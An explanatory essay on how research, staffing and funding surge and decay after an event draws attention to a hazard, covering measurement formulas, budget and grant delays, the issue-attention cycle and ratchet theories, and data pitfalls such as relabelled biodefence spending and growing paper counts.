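# Surges of research, staffing and funding after a hazard gains public attention: how late, how large and how lasting

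## What counts as a surge, and how its lag, size and decay are defined

When a disaster, an outbreak or a discovery brings a hazard to public notice, governments, universities and charities often put more work into that hazard. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the US Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments changed aviation security around the world. A surge is the part of such an increase that would not have happened without the event. People who study surges try to measure how soon they start, how high they go and how quickly they fade, using published papers, research budgets, agency staff numbers and charitable grants.

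The answers can serve as base rates. A base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. To estimate how much help will arrive for a newly prominent hazard, such as harm from advanced AI, someone can start from what happened with oil spills, epidemics and terrorist attacks, then consider whether those cases are similar enough.

### Why the size of later help matters now

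The value of work today depends on how much work other people will do later. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that specific research on a distant risk could be worth less than a tenth of the same research some decades later, partly because others might have done it anyway. He also saw a reason to start early. Some work has to be done in stages, and late funding cannot make up for the lost time. A surge should therefore replace early work best where many people can work in parallel.

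*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives a formula for the value of extra work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. The chance of solving the problem rises roughly with the logarithm of x, the total work done before the solution is needed, so one extra unit of work adds a chance proportional to 1/x. If a surge triples x, an extra unit adds a third as much to the chance of success.

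He applied this to AI safety and compared the value of work aimed at two scenarios: human-level AI within 20 years, and human-level AI 20 to 70 years away. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess how many times more work the problem would receive in the later scenario, and their five guesses were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. With the median of 10, and median guesses for the other terms, work aimed at the early scenario came out about three times as valuable. The result depends heavily on which guess is used. With 1.4, work aimed at the early scenario is worth less than half as much as work aimed at the later one, and with 30 it is worth about ten times as much.

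The calculation assumes that work today does not change the amount of later work. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that early work compounds into more work, the later scenario was about 50% more valuable. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for a surge set off by an outside event, though Ord noted that early research can give a subject the academic standing that later attracts mainstream researchers.

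### Events, effort and baselines

A salience event is an occurrence, such as an outbreak, attack, accident or product release, that sharply raises public and official attention to a hazard. The nearest term in political science is "focusing event", which John Kingdon coined in 1984 and Thomas Birkland later defined more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm, the harm falls or could fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

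Birkland called these events only "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will move an agenda, and many disasters do not. A planner who averages only the events that led to surges can estimate how big a surge tends to be once it has started, but not how likely one is to happen.

Slow hazards fit the definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against it and found that the pandemic was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, and had no single location. The looser term "salience event" covers such cases, but someone has to choose the event's date. For an epidemic, this could be the first report, the first domestic death or the official declaration of an emergency, and the choice can create or remove a lag of a few months. An analyst should therefore set the rule for choosing the date before looking at the effort data.

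Effort is an input, the work that goes into understanding or reducing a hazard, and analysts measure it in papers, money or staff. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters put more money into existing programmes without a close look at whether those programmes work. Counts can also rise when researchers relabel existing work under the newly prominent heading.

The baseline is the effort expected without the event, usually the earlier trend carried forward. Excess effort is observed effort minus the baseline.

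### The formulas, with an invented example

Year 0 is the year of the event. E(t) is effort in year t, B(t) is the baseline for that year, and X(t) = E(t) − B(t) is the excess.

- Onset lag is the first t at which E(t) clearly exceeds B(t). "Clearly" needs a rule, such as an excess of more than twice the usual yearly scatter around the old trend.
- Time to peak is p, the year in which E(t) is highest.
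- Peak ratio = E(p) ÷ B(p).
- Cumulative excess effort = the sum of X(t) from the event to a stated end year.
- Half-life of the excess = (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 ÷ ln[X(t₁) ÷ X(t₂)], where t₁ is usually the peak year and t₂ a later one.
- Residual level in year t = E(t) ÷ B(t).

The half-life formula assumes that the excess shrinks by the same proportion every year.

In a hypothetical example, baseline effort on a hazard starts at 100 and grows 5% a year. Actual effort peaks at 300 in year 2 and falls to 200 by year 6. The other values below are placeholders that assume effort falls by a constant percentage each year after the peak.

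| Year | Baseline | Effort | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 105 | 150 | 45 |
| 2 | 110 | 300 | 190 |
| 3 | 116 | 261 | 146 |
| 4 | 122 | 233 | 112 |
| 5 | 128 | 214 | 86 |
| 6 | 134 | 200 | 66 |

The onset lag is one year and the time to peak is two years. The peak ratio is 300 ÷ 110.25, or about 2.7. Cumulative excess over the six years is about 645, more than six years of work at the old level. The residual level in year 6 is 200 ÷ 134, or about 1.5.

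The excess falls from 189.75 to 65.99 in four years, a ratio of 2.88. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.056, so the half-life is 4 × 0.693 ÷ 1.056, or about 2.6 years. The same formula applied to the raw series, which falls from 300 to 200, gives a half-life of about 6.8 years.

Both figures are calculated correctly from the same surge. Using the raw series means assuming a baseline of zero, as if nobody would have worked on the hazard without the event. If the true baseline is positive and not shrinking, the half-life from the raw series is always too long, so a half-life from a source that gives no baseline is best read as an upper limit.

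Choosing a baseline does not settle the matter, because the growth rate matters too. Here are the same two observations, 300 in year 2 and 200 in year 6, against three baselines that all start at 100:

| Baseline growth per year | Peak ratio | Half-life of excess (years) | Residual level, year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The peak ratio barely changes, but the half-life changes by a factor of three. With 15% growth, the baseline passes 200 before year 6, leaving no excess to halve. Estimates of how high surges go should therefore be much more reliable than estimates of how long they last, especially in fields that were already growing fast.

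The half-life also changes with the end date if effort settles above its old path instead of falling back to it, and scholars dispute which happens. If the excess in the example stays at 66 after year 6, the half-life from year 2 to year 10 becomes 5.2 years. Readers therefore need the end year and the residual level to interpret a half-life.

### Four kinds of series and their built-in delays

Each kind of record runs late for reasons unconnected with how worried anyone is.

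Research budgets follow an annual cycle. Work on a US President's budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, according to *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (Fiorentino 2023), a briefing for Congress. The US Department of Education's *Budget Process* gives about 15 months, and describes agencies as working on three fiscal years at once, spending one budget while seeking the next from Congress and planning the one after. If an event happens just after an agency has settled its request, funding to respond to it may have to wait a full year for the next round, unless Congress passes an emergency supplement.

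After a legislature authorises money (an appropriation), an agency still has to pay it out (an outlay). The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2025), expects agencies to spend about three-quarters of added federal research funding within two years and to need up to seven years, on average, to spend it all. A single surge therefore has a sharp early peak in appropriations and a lower, later one in outlays, and the two series will give different half-lives. Budgets can also change when concern does not, for example as the number of people entitled to benefits changes. Partly for this reason, Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted changes to government organisations instead, but they tallied them by decade, which is too coarse to reveal a lag of two years.

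Much research money also has to pass through a grant competition. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, peer review comes four or five months after the application deadline and the advisory council meets at about seven months, according to *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Officials then work out how much money remains, check for conflicts of interest and overlapping grants, and balance the mix of projects they fund (NIH 2026). NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* puts the whole wait at 8 to 20 months for applications that succeed on the first try, and its *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date* says 10 to 12 months is usual. Agencies can fall well behind their usual pace. Good Science Project's *US science agencies have money; can they spend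 it?* put new awards at the National Science Foundation about 70% below their historical pace, despite a strong appropriation for fiscal 2026.

Laboratories also take time to spend their grants. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, used university payment records to track spending on the R01, the standard NIH grant, which usually lasts four to five years. Spending rose during the first year, stayed roughly flat, then tapered in the last. If the stages ran end to end (18 months for the budget, 11 for the competition and 12 for the rise in spending), a grant prompted by an event would reach full spending nearly three and a half years after it. Agencies can shorten this lag by redirecting money they already hold. Spending on the grant then continues for years after interest has gone, so some of the apparent persistence of research funding is due only to the length of grants.

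Publications that depend on new money come later still, because researchers must do the work, write it up and wait months for journal reviewers. Papers that need no new money, such as commentaries, can appear within weeks. A publication series may therefore rise early with the commentaries and again when the funded studies arrive. Publication counts can also fail to show the effect of a change in funding. Tham found that when a renewal came late, laboratories with a single R01 cut their spending by 94% at the lowest point, relative to laboratories without a gap, but his estimates for publications were too imprecise to tell whether output had changed.

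Agencies usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), with one FTE being one person's full working time for a year. Hiring has to wait for money, and then advertising, selection and often security clearance together take months. An inspector who starts halfway through the year counts as half an FTE, so annual averaging adds a little more delay and makes the first year of a hiring drive look smaller than it was.

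Philanthropy can respond fastest, because a foundation's board may approve a grant within weeks, but the grants appear late in public records. US private foundations report them in annual tax filings, which are due about four and a half months after the financial year ends, with a six-month extension on request. A grant made in January may not appear for nearly two years, so the data tend to show an apparent decline in the latest year. Multi-year grants also make databases hard to compare, since one may record the whole sum in the year it was promised and another may spread it over the years in which it is paid.

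### Separating the event from the trend

Drawing a baseline by eye invites wishful choices. Interrupted time series analysis is the more disciplined version, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard method. With time t counted from the event, the analyst fits

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃t·D(t)

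where Y is the outcome and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old trend is β₀ + β₁t, and carrying it forward supplies the baseline. The jump at the event is β₂, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Lopez Bernal and colleagues worked through 59 months of Italian hospital admissions for acute coronary events around the smoking ban of January 2005, and estimated a drop of 11% below the expected level.

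A surge rises and then fades, so the analyst needs a temporary term or a separate slope for the decline, rather than a single permanent jump. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say analysts must choose the shape and the lag before looking at the outcome, because picking whichever fits best leads them to mistake chance variation for a real effect. The built-in delays give a reason, independent of the data, to look for a rise in outlays two or three years after an event instead of in the next quarter.

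The old trend does not account for other changes that happened at the same time, such as a general expansion of science funding. To correct for this, the analyst can use a comparison series from a field that the expansion affected but the event did not, and study the gap between the two fields. Suppose a general expansion lifts every field 20% above its trend from year 2 of the invented example. The expected effort in year 6 is then 161 instead of 134, the excess is 39 instead of 66, and the half-life is 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

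Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested ways of using a comparison series on simulated data with known effects. The most reliable was to subtract one series from the other and fit the model to the difference, with a flexible curve for any remaining drift. This method stayed reliable even when the two series had been drifting apart before the event, which they found statistical tests often miss. Their shortest series had 24 points, but records of effort on a hazard are mostly annual, and few have 24 years of good data around a single event.

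An unaffected comparison field is harder to find for effort than for hospital admissions, because work on different hazards draws on the same money. If an agency pays for work on a new virus by cutting work on influenza, the gap between the two fields grows by both the rise and the cut, so subtracting one field's change from the other's overstates the surge. A comparison field with a different funder avoids most of this problem, but it may not reflect any expansion of the affected field's own funder.

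## Two accounts of what follows a peak: effort falls back, or settles at a higher level

Scholars disagree about whether an increase in effort lasts after the event that caused it. Some expect the increase to fade as the public loses interest. Others expect much of it to last, because the agencies, laws and taxes created in response stay in place.

The two accounts give very different totals of extra work. Suppose a surge triples effort that would otherwise have stayed flat. If all the extra effort fades, halving every two years, it adds up over the next twenty years to about six years of work at the old level. If half of it fades at that rate and the other half stays, the total is about 23 years.

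### Downs and the loss of interest

The American economist Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, gave the best-known account of how interest fades, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. He was writing when concern about pollution had grown far faster than pollution itself.

Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle begins with a bad condition that already worries some experts but that most people ignore. Downs called this the pre-problem stage, and thought conditions were usually worse then than when the public notices. Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, then bring "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened, but they also believe the country can solve the problem soon, partly because voters press politicians to say so.

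In the third stage, the public learns that solving the problem would take more than money, because many problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog and congestion, for example, but their owners want to keep driving. In the fourth stage, interest slowly declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened and stop thinking about the subject, and others are bored. By then, another problem has usually reached its own stage of alarm and draws attention away from the first. The last stage is a long period of slight attention with occasional revivals.

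In Downs's account, the problems that go through the cycle tend to have three features. They hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, they come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. An oil spill fits well, since it hurts one stretch of coast, comes from an industry that supplies nearly everyone, and is dramatic enough for television for only a few weeks. COVID-19 fits badly because it disrupted almost everybody's life.

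He also wrote that the institutions and programmes a government creates while interest is high "almost always persist", and that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort on average than undiscovered ones. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as an issue. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme the Office had launched, outlived both.

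The founder of the falling-back account expected attention to collapse but effort to fall only part of the way. People who cite him for the view that surges have no lasting effect overstate his position.

### Panic and neglect

The harsher version comes from public health. A working group that the World Bank convened after the West African Ebola epidemic used the phrase "panic and neglect" in the title of its 2017 report on paying for pandemic preparedness. On this account, governments and donors spend heavily while an outbreak is in the news, then let laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff run down until the next one. The group wanted countries to pay for preparedness from their ordinary budgets, so that funding would not depend on alarm about an outbreak.

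This mechanism differs from the one Downs described because it can operate even when nobody benefits from the problem and a majority suffers from it. Interest fades because preparedness has no visible result in a year without an outbreak, so it competes badly with programmes whose results voters can see. Each new outbreak should then raise effort again from roughly the same low level as before.

A 2026 finding seems to support the view that effort falls back after a peak. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a World Health Organization (WHO) group set up after the Ebola epidemic, concluded in its final report that the world is less safe from viral outbreaks than before COVID-19. "Reforms have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk", it wrote, as quoted in Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now than before*. The article also describes how the Trump administration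 cut infectious disease research, dismantled the US Agency for International Development and withdrew the United States, the WHO's largest funder, from the organisation. Meanwhile, WHO members had struggled for months to finish a pandemic treaty because they could not agree on how countries should share information about new pathogens.

The board's judgement is weaker evidence for falling back than it looks, because the board was judging safety, which depends on the hazard as well as on the effort against it. Its reasons for the growing risk included armed conflict, climate change and declining trust in health institutions. Reforms can add to the effort even if they lag behind a growing risk. Preparedness spending could be well above its 2019 level even though the world is less safe than it was then, and only a spending series can show whether it is. The American cuts are also hard to attribute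 to boredom alone, since one administration made them deliberately and another might not have.

### Displacement, ratchets and punctuations

The opposing tradition began with the effect of wars on public spending. In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman studied British public spending since 1890 and proposed the "displacement effect". In quiet times, they argued, voters' sense of a tolerable tax burden holds spending down. A war breaks that limit. When peace returns, taxes fall only part of the way, because people have grown used to paying more and because the war has exposed social needs that the government now takes on. Spending then stays at a higher level until the next upheaval.

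In 1987 the economic historian Robert Higgs made a similar argument about American crises, comparing the process to a ratchet, which turns one way and locks. He was more interested in government powers than in spending. Emergency programmes leave behind statutes, officials, legal precedents and a public used to them, so after a crisis the government can do things it could not do before.

The displacement effect may not hold for a single hazard, because it concerns total spending. A government can keep its wartime taxes but move the money to housing or schools, so that total spending stays higher while effort on the original problem falls back to its earlier level. Some of the higher spending after a war also goes to interest on war debts and veterans' pensions, which is not new effort. Higgs's mechanism applies better to a single hazard, because an agency with a legal duty to inspect oil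 tankers will usually keep inspecting them.

The third member of this family is punctuated equilibrium, a term the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed from palaeontology for a 1993 book. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they write that most American policies "seem remarkably resistant to change" most of the time and vary little from year to year, but that in a few areas a crisis or a newly noticed problem brings rapid change.

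Their explanation is that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. While a policy area gets no outside attention, a small circle of agencies, legislative committees and interest groups runs it and absorbs most pressure for change (negative feedback). When attention arrives, it brings in new participants with different ideas about the problem, and each change makes the next one easier (positive feedback). The area then stabilises under its new arrangements. Because the upheaval can end old programmes as well as start new ones, effort need not settle at a higher level.

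On this account, even brief attention matters a great deal. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, say that serious policy change becomes likely when a government pays more attention to an issue. They reject an older view that political elites make a show of caring about issues they intend to do nothing about.

The usual evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes from budgets, where yearly changes in spending categories include a great many tiny ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. This is good evidence against smooth adjustment, but it does not show what follows a peak, because a distribution of yearly changes leaves out their order. A budget that goes from 100 to 300 and stays there adds one very large change to the distribution, while one that goes from 100 to 300 and back to 100 adds two. An excess of very large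 changes is therefore consistent with either account.

### What each account predicts

One equation covers all of these accounts. The excess t years after the peak is

X(t) = S + F × 2^(−t/h)

where S is the part that settles, F is the part that fades and h is the half-life of the fading part. If effort falls back completely, S is zero. The displacement and ratchet accounts make S a large share of the peak excess, S + F.

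None of the accounts came with numbers attached, so the table below translates them into the measures used for surges.

| Account | Onset lag | Peak ratio | Half-life of the excess | Residual level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle: public attention | Short | Large | Short | A little above 1 |
| Issue-attention cycle: institutions | As long as legislation takes | Moderate | Long | Above 1 |
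| Panic and neglect | Short, through emergency money | Large | Short | About 1, until the next outbreak |
| Displacement and ratchet | Short | Large | Short for the temporary part only | Well above 1 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Hard to predict | Close to the level that lasts | Long | Well above 1, or below 1 after a cut |

The two accounts largely agree on how soon effort rises and how high it goes, but they differ on the last two columns, which are the hardest to measure. Downs also allowed the length of each stage to vary from issue to issue, so a slow decline would not refute his account.

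### The test on American agencies

Peters and Hogwood made the most direct test of the cycle on government rather than public opinion. They first pointed out that the theory leaves unclear whether the public learns the cost of solving a problem before or after the government responds. If people learn it before, interest may fade without the government setting anything up. If they learn it after, which is common because costs often become clear only when officials try to carry out a law, the surge has already produced programmes and agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct".

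They collected 2,071 organisational changes made between March 1933 and July 1982 from the *US Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, and sorted them into 15 policy areas and a category for the rest. Each change was a new organisation, the replacement of an old one by one or more successors, or an abolition without replacement. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Defence peaked in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s.

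They then compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In seven of the twelve areas that people mentioned, organisational activity and public concern peaked in the same decade. In four, activity peaked one decade later, and in one, welfare, it peaked earlier. If the peaks had fallen at random among five decades, only two or three of the twelve would have matched, so the link looks real. The link is weaker for new organisations alone, where five peaks coincided with public concern, four came after it and three before.

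Organisations were replaced much more often than they were abolished. Their tables list 786 new organisations and 973 replacements, which leaves 312 abolitions by subtraction, about one for every three replacements. Some replacements corrected mistakes officials had made by doing too much too quickly, and others were the only practical way to add something new to an existing programme. The environment, the issue for which the cycle was devised, had the highest share of abolitions, at 11 of its 33 changes. All 11 came after 1969, a period in which only six new environmental organisations appeared.

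Peters and Hogwood also concluded that activity after a peak ran 66% higher on average than before it, in five areas where they could make the comparison. They read this as support for the expectation that problems keep a higher level of effort once they have been through the cycle. The result is less solid than it sounds. Their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" runs to mid-1982, so a comparison needs yearly rates. The table gives these for the five areas whose total activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s. (Education, which they included, had its highest total in the 1970s, with no later decade to compare.)

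| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before | Changes per year after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Three areas were busier after the peak than before it, and two were quieter. Housing was among the quieter ones, but its "before" period was the New Deal, President Roosevelt's recovery programme of the 1930s, which was itself a surge. The Cold War would have kept defence busy regardless of any lasting effect of the Second World War.

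The bigger difficulty is that the study counts organisational changes and doesn't measure size. An agency that doubles its staff and never reorganises adds nothing to the count, while a shrinking field full of mergers adds a lot. The study therefore shows that organisations outlast public interest, usually in altered form, but not how much work they went on doing.

### The test on Canadian debates

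In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) counted how often six issues, including acid rain, nuclear power and drug abuse, came up in Canada's federal Parliament between 1977 and 1992. In a 1997 article, he had tested the issue-attention cycle and punctuated equilibrium against data series on nuclear energy and acid rain from the same years, and had found little support for either.

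He studied the six issues with spectral analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths. Regular cycles produce spikes in the result, while random events would leave it roughly flat. All six issues had fairly strong cycles, most of them short. Acid rain came up in yearly and half-yearly cycles, and nuclear power in four-month and six-month cycles. The longest cycle was 30 months, for capital punishment.

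Waves of four or six months look more like the result of a legislature's timetable than of a public discovering a problem and tiring of it. Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", would roughly have expected this. He held that many openings for new policy come on a schedule, with elections and budgets, while others follow unpredictable accidents.

Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, objected that these tests had major flaws in their data, their statistics and Howlett's reading of the theories. He also thought the theories themselves had empirical problems. Howlett (1999), in his *Rejoinder to Stuart Soroka*, replied that he had never meant his articles to be definitive. He also denied that the cycle applies only to "unexciting problems", and said he could not find that restriction in Downs's original. Soroka seems to be right on this point, because one of the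 three features Downs listed is that a problem lacks exciting qualities or has lost them.

Spectral analysis detects waves that repeat, but an issue might rise and fade only once in sixteen years. Correcting a series for its trend, as Howlett did, can also remove part of such a slow movement. His result is evidence against regular, repeated cycles of concern, but much weaker evidence about what happens after one large event. It is also based on mentions in Parliament, which measure attention rather than work.

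Critics of the cycle have since argued that it has too many stages, that it ignores how one issue can raise or suppress interest in another, and that new institutions can sustain attention. The last point matters most here because an agency publishes reports, requests money and appears before committees every year, and so may sustain some of the interest that would justify its budget. A permanent office could therefore also slow the decline in publications and funding on a hazard.

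Better data for such tests now exist. *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, 2011) introduced studies that used the same categories to measure government attention to policies in 11 countries over several decades.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Two measurements of the excess are not enough to tell whether effort is falling back or settling at a higher level. In the invented surge used earlier to show the formulas, the excess was 190 at the peak in year 2 and 66 in year 6. If all of it is fading, the excess in year 10 should be about 23. If it is 58 instead, most of the year 6 excess had already settled.

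With three equally spaced readings X₁, X₂ and X₃, the settled part is

S = (X₁X₃ − X₂²) ÷ (X₁ + X₃ − 2X₂)

Readings of 190, 66 and 58 give a settling level, S, of about 57, while readings of 190, 66 and 23 give almost zero. An analyst therefore needs at least three well-spaced readings and about a decade of data after the event. Most claims about recent surges rest on less data than that.

A baseline that leaves out growth can also make a complete fall look like a ratchet. If effort in the example had returned to its old trend by year 10, it would still be 63% above its level before the event. Any before-and-after comparison has this weakness, including the claim that problems receive more effort once they have been through the cycle. Most kinds of public spending and research grew over the twentieth century, whether or not an event drew attention to them.

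Both accounts can be right about the same hazard if they describe different kinds of effort. Emergency funding has an end date, so it should fall back. Removing jobs and duties created by statute takes a further decision, so they should last longer, although a legislature can keep an agency but cut its funding. Research papers probably follow both patterns, since some researchers work on a subject only while it is prominent and others make their careers in it. After the same event, appropriations could therefore fall quickly while staff numbers fall slowly, and an analyst who measured only one would draw the wrong general conclusion.

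The level at which effort settles may depend on whether the government acts before public attention fades. If attention halved every six months, an eighth of it would be left after 18 months, roughly the lead time of an ordinary US budget. An emergency law passed in the first few months would come while attention was still near its peak. If so, effort should settle at a higher level after events that led to a new statute or agency within a year or so than after equally shocking events that did not. A fair test would have to account for legislators being more likely to create a permanent body for a hazard they already expect to last.

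## The objection that measured surges overstate new effort, and the data problems behind it

People who think effort falls back after a peak and people who think it settles above its old path both assume that the recorded rise was new work. Sceptics doubt this because part of any rise is general growth that would have happened without the event. Researchers and agencies also relabel existing work with the newly prominent name, and managers move people and money over from other problems.

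Suppose spending on a hazard rises from 100 to 300 after an event. General growth might account for 10 of the extra 200, renamed programmes for 70 and transfers from other hazards for 50, which leaves 70 of new money. The transferred money also pays for work on the hazard, so the event adds 120 to spending on that hazard but only 70 to spending on all hazards together.

Budget records rarely allow an exact split like the one in this invented example, but they often show whether an error overstates or understates a surge. Some errors make surges look smaller or shorter than they were.

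### Renamed work and widening categories

The surge in US spending on biodefence, meaning protection against deliberate attacks with germs or toxins, is well documented. The anthrax attacks that followed 11 September 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases then funded at least 60 major initiatives in three years, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of the institute's work. Eight of the new research centres had "Biodefense and Emerging Infectious Diseases" in their title, so one heading covered both weapons and natural outbreaks.

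Analysts at a health security centre in Baltimore totalled federal biodefence funding every year. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) counted $6.69 billion in the request for FY2014, the fiscal year ending in September 2014. They classed a programme as solely for biodefence if it dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. One example was BioWatch, a programme for detecting attacks early. Programmes with wider aims, such as grants to prepare hospitals for any disaster, accounted for 88% of the total. In the previous year's edition, Franco and Sell found that $574 million of a $5.54 billion request, about a tenth, was solely for biodefence.

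Readers who see only the total can easily mistake it for research spending. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts investment in "civilian biodefense research" since 2001 at about $79 billion. That matches Sell and Watson's total for FY2001 to FY2014, which also covers hospital grants, vaccine stockpiles and National Guard response teams. The NIH accounts for $18.5 billion of that total, and programmes solely for biodefence account for $13.9 billion.

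A wide category can exaggerate a surge if its definition widens during the series. Suppose work aimed squarely at a hazard rises from 10 to 50, a peak ratio of 5, while loosely related work stays at 90. Counting the related work throughout gives a rise from 100 to 140, so the excess of 40 is correct but the peak ratio of 1.4 is too low. Counting it only after the event gives a rise from 10 to 140, a peak ratio of 14. The wider definition also makes the later decline look slow, because the related work carries on after interest has gone.

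Sell and Watson's tables contain several changes of this kind. The Food and Drug Administration's "Food Defense" line, worth $2.3 billion over the 14 years, was previously labelled "Food Safety". Funding for the National Guard's response teams rose from $53 million to $188 million in FY2013, mainly because the Defense Department had moved other units into the programme. That transfer made up more than half of the department's apparent increase in biodefence funding that year. The department's Cooperative Biological Engagement programme first appears in FY2010 with $169 million, which looks like a surge, but funding fell that year, since the lines it replaced had received $177 million the year before.

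For FY2015 the analysts widened their analysis to "health security", which includes nuclear, chemical and pandemic hazards. Of the $12.5 billion requested, $1.5 billion (12%) was for biodefence. Joining the $12.5 billion total to the old series would make effort appear almost to double in a year. The biodefence share was similar two years later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017) put the FY2017 total at $13.71 billion, and its figures imply about $1.6 billion for biosecurity.

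The narrow group had also changed to include programmes "primarily" about biodefence. Under the new definition, the FY2014 total was about $1.7 billion, compared with the $835 million Sell and Watson had found in that year's budget request. Some of the difference may come from comparing a request with a later estimate, but the new definition probably explains most of it.

Whether funding appears to have declined also depends on how broadly an analyst defines biodefence spending. Between FY2006 and FY2013, funding solely for biodefence fell by 23%, while the broader total stayed level. Neither result is fully reliable. Agencies merged some biodefence programmes into larger budget lines, and Sell and Watson then had to count each whole line, which inflated the broader total.

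How much a sceptic should discount a measured surge varies a lot between funding categories. The US Defense Department received about $6 billion for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, in the years after 2001. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that $4.3 billion of it was for biological threats, so a total for countermeasures would mostly be biodefence funding.

The best correction is to apply one definition to every year, including those before the event. The US Department of Health and Human Services does something similar for programmes that move between offices. Its *FY 2017 Budget in Brief* restated earlier years to match the current arrangement, so that increases and decreases "reflect true funding changes". Another way is to follow a few named programmes instead of a total. *Public Health Preparedness Funding* (Watson, Watson and Sell, 2017) does this for federal preparedness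 programmes from 2001 to 2017. Where neither is possible, a strict count and a loose count give a rough lower and upper limit.

For accounts that mix research with other work, the totals in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding* generally rely on each agency's own report of how much is research. Outsiders cannot always check that split, and an agency seeking money for a prominent hazard has a reason to report a high research figure.

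### Growing denominators

Paper counts rise even when nobody's interest has changed, because researchers publish more every year. Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, corrected for this with a normalised paper rate. For a disease d in year y,

NPR(d, y) = papers on d published in y ÷ all medical and biological papers published in y

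Kagan and colleagues drew on more than 35 million articles and matched papers to nine diseases by title. They left out papers with fewer than five references to exclude items such as news columns. More than a million papers in medicine and biology now appear each year, and they point out that raw totals can hide a decline in a disease's share of them. If a disease had 200 papers when the field published 1 million, and 250 when the field published 1.5 million, its count would have risen by 25% but its share of the field's papers would have fallen by 17%.

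Raw counts mainly overstate how long a surge lasts. The invented surge used earlier to show the formulas had a raw half-life of 6.8 years. If the whole field grows by 5% a year, the half-life of the normalised rate is 4.6 years. The half-life of the excess is shorter still, at 2.6 years, because dividing by the field removes general growth but not the ordinary work that would have happened anyway. To measure a surge, an analyst also has to subtract the rate from before the event.

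The method assumes that, without the event, the disease would have kept a constant share of the field. If its share was already growing, the normalised rate overstates the event's effect by including growth that would have happened anyway. A very large surge also distorts the rates for other diseases. The surge in COVID-19 papers from 2020 onwards enlarged the denominator, so an unrelated disease's share could fall even if work on it did not decline.

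A new disease presents a different problem, because no earlier papers use its name. There were no papers on SARS before the outbreak of 2002 to 2004, so the baseline is zero and the ratio of peak to baseline is infinite. Some of the people who wrote about SARS had presumably been studying other coronaviruses, so counting papers on all coronaviruses would give a baseline above zero and a more believable ratio.

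Title searches also miss papers. The search by Kagan and colleagues found 73% of the papers that PubMed, the main index of medical research, listed under the diseases. If a search misses the same fraction every year, the ratios and half-lives are still correct. But authors may be more likely to put a disease in the title while it is in the news, which would raise the measured peak and make the decline look faster. Searches also catch some unrelated papers, for example when an acronym has more than one meaning.

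### The year in which money is counted

Inflation is the easiest of these problems to fix. Sell and Watson's total was nearly unchanged, at $5.84 billion in FY2006 and $5.86 billion in FY2013, but US consumer prices rose by about 16% over that period, so the money bought roughly 13% less. Peaks usually come soon after the event, so inflation hardly affects the peak ratio, but it makes decay look slower and can hide it completely. Converting every year's figure to constant prices corrects this, preferably with an index of research costs where the money pays for research.

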